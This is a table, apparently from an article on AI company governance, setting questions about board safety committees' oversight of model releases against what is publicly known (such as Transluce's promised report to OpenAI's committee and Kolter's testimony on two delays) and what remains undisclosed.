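| Can directors check what management tells them? | Transluce's promise of an unredacted report to OpenAI's committee | The committees' budgets, staff and advisers |
| Do they hear from testers without executives present? | Very little | Whether private sessions take place, and how often |
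| Have they ever changed a decision? | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays at OpenAI | Which models, for how long and why |
| Do they record reasons and dissent? | Companies' own explanations of major releases | The directors' reasons and votes |
| Does anyone verify the conditions they set? | Some outside assessors' reports | Overdue conditions and repeated extensions |
| What happens to people who raise concerns? | Disputed dismissals that reach the press | Their pay, promotions and departures compared with colleagues' |
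| Has the board rehearsed stopping a model? | Very little | Dates, response times and faults found |
| How many findings did people raise, and how many did directors act on or overrule? | No regular count | The yearly totals |
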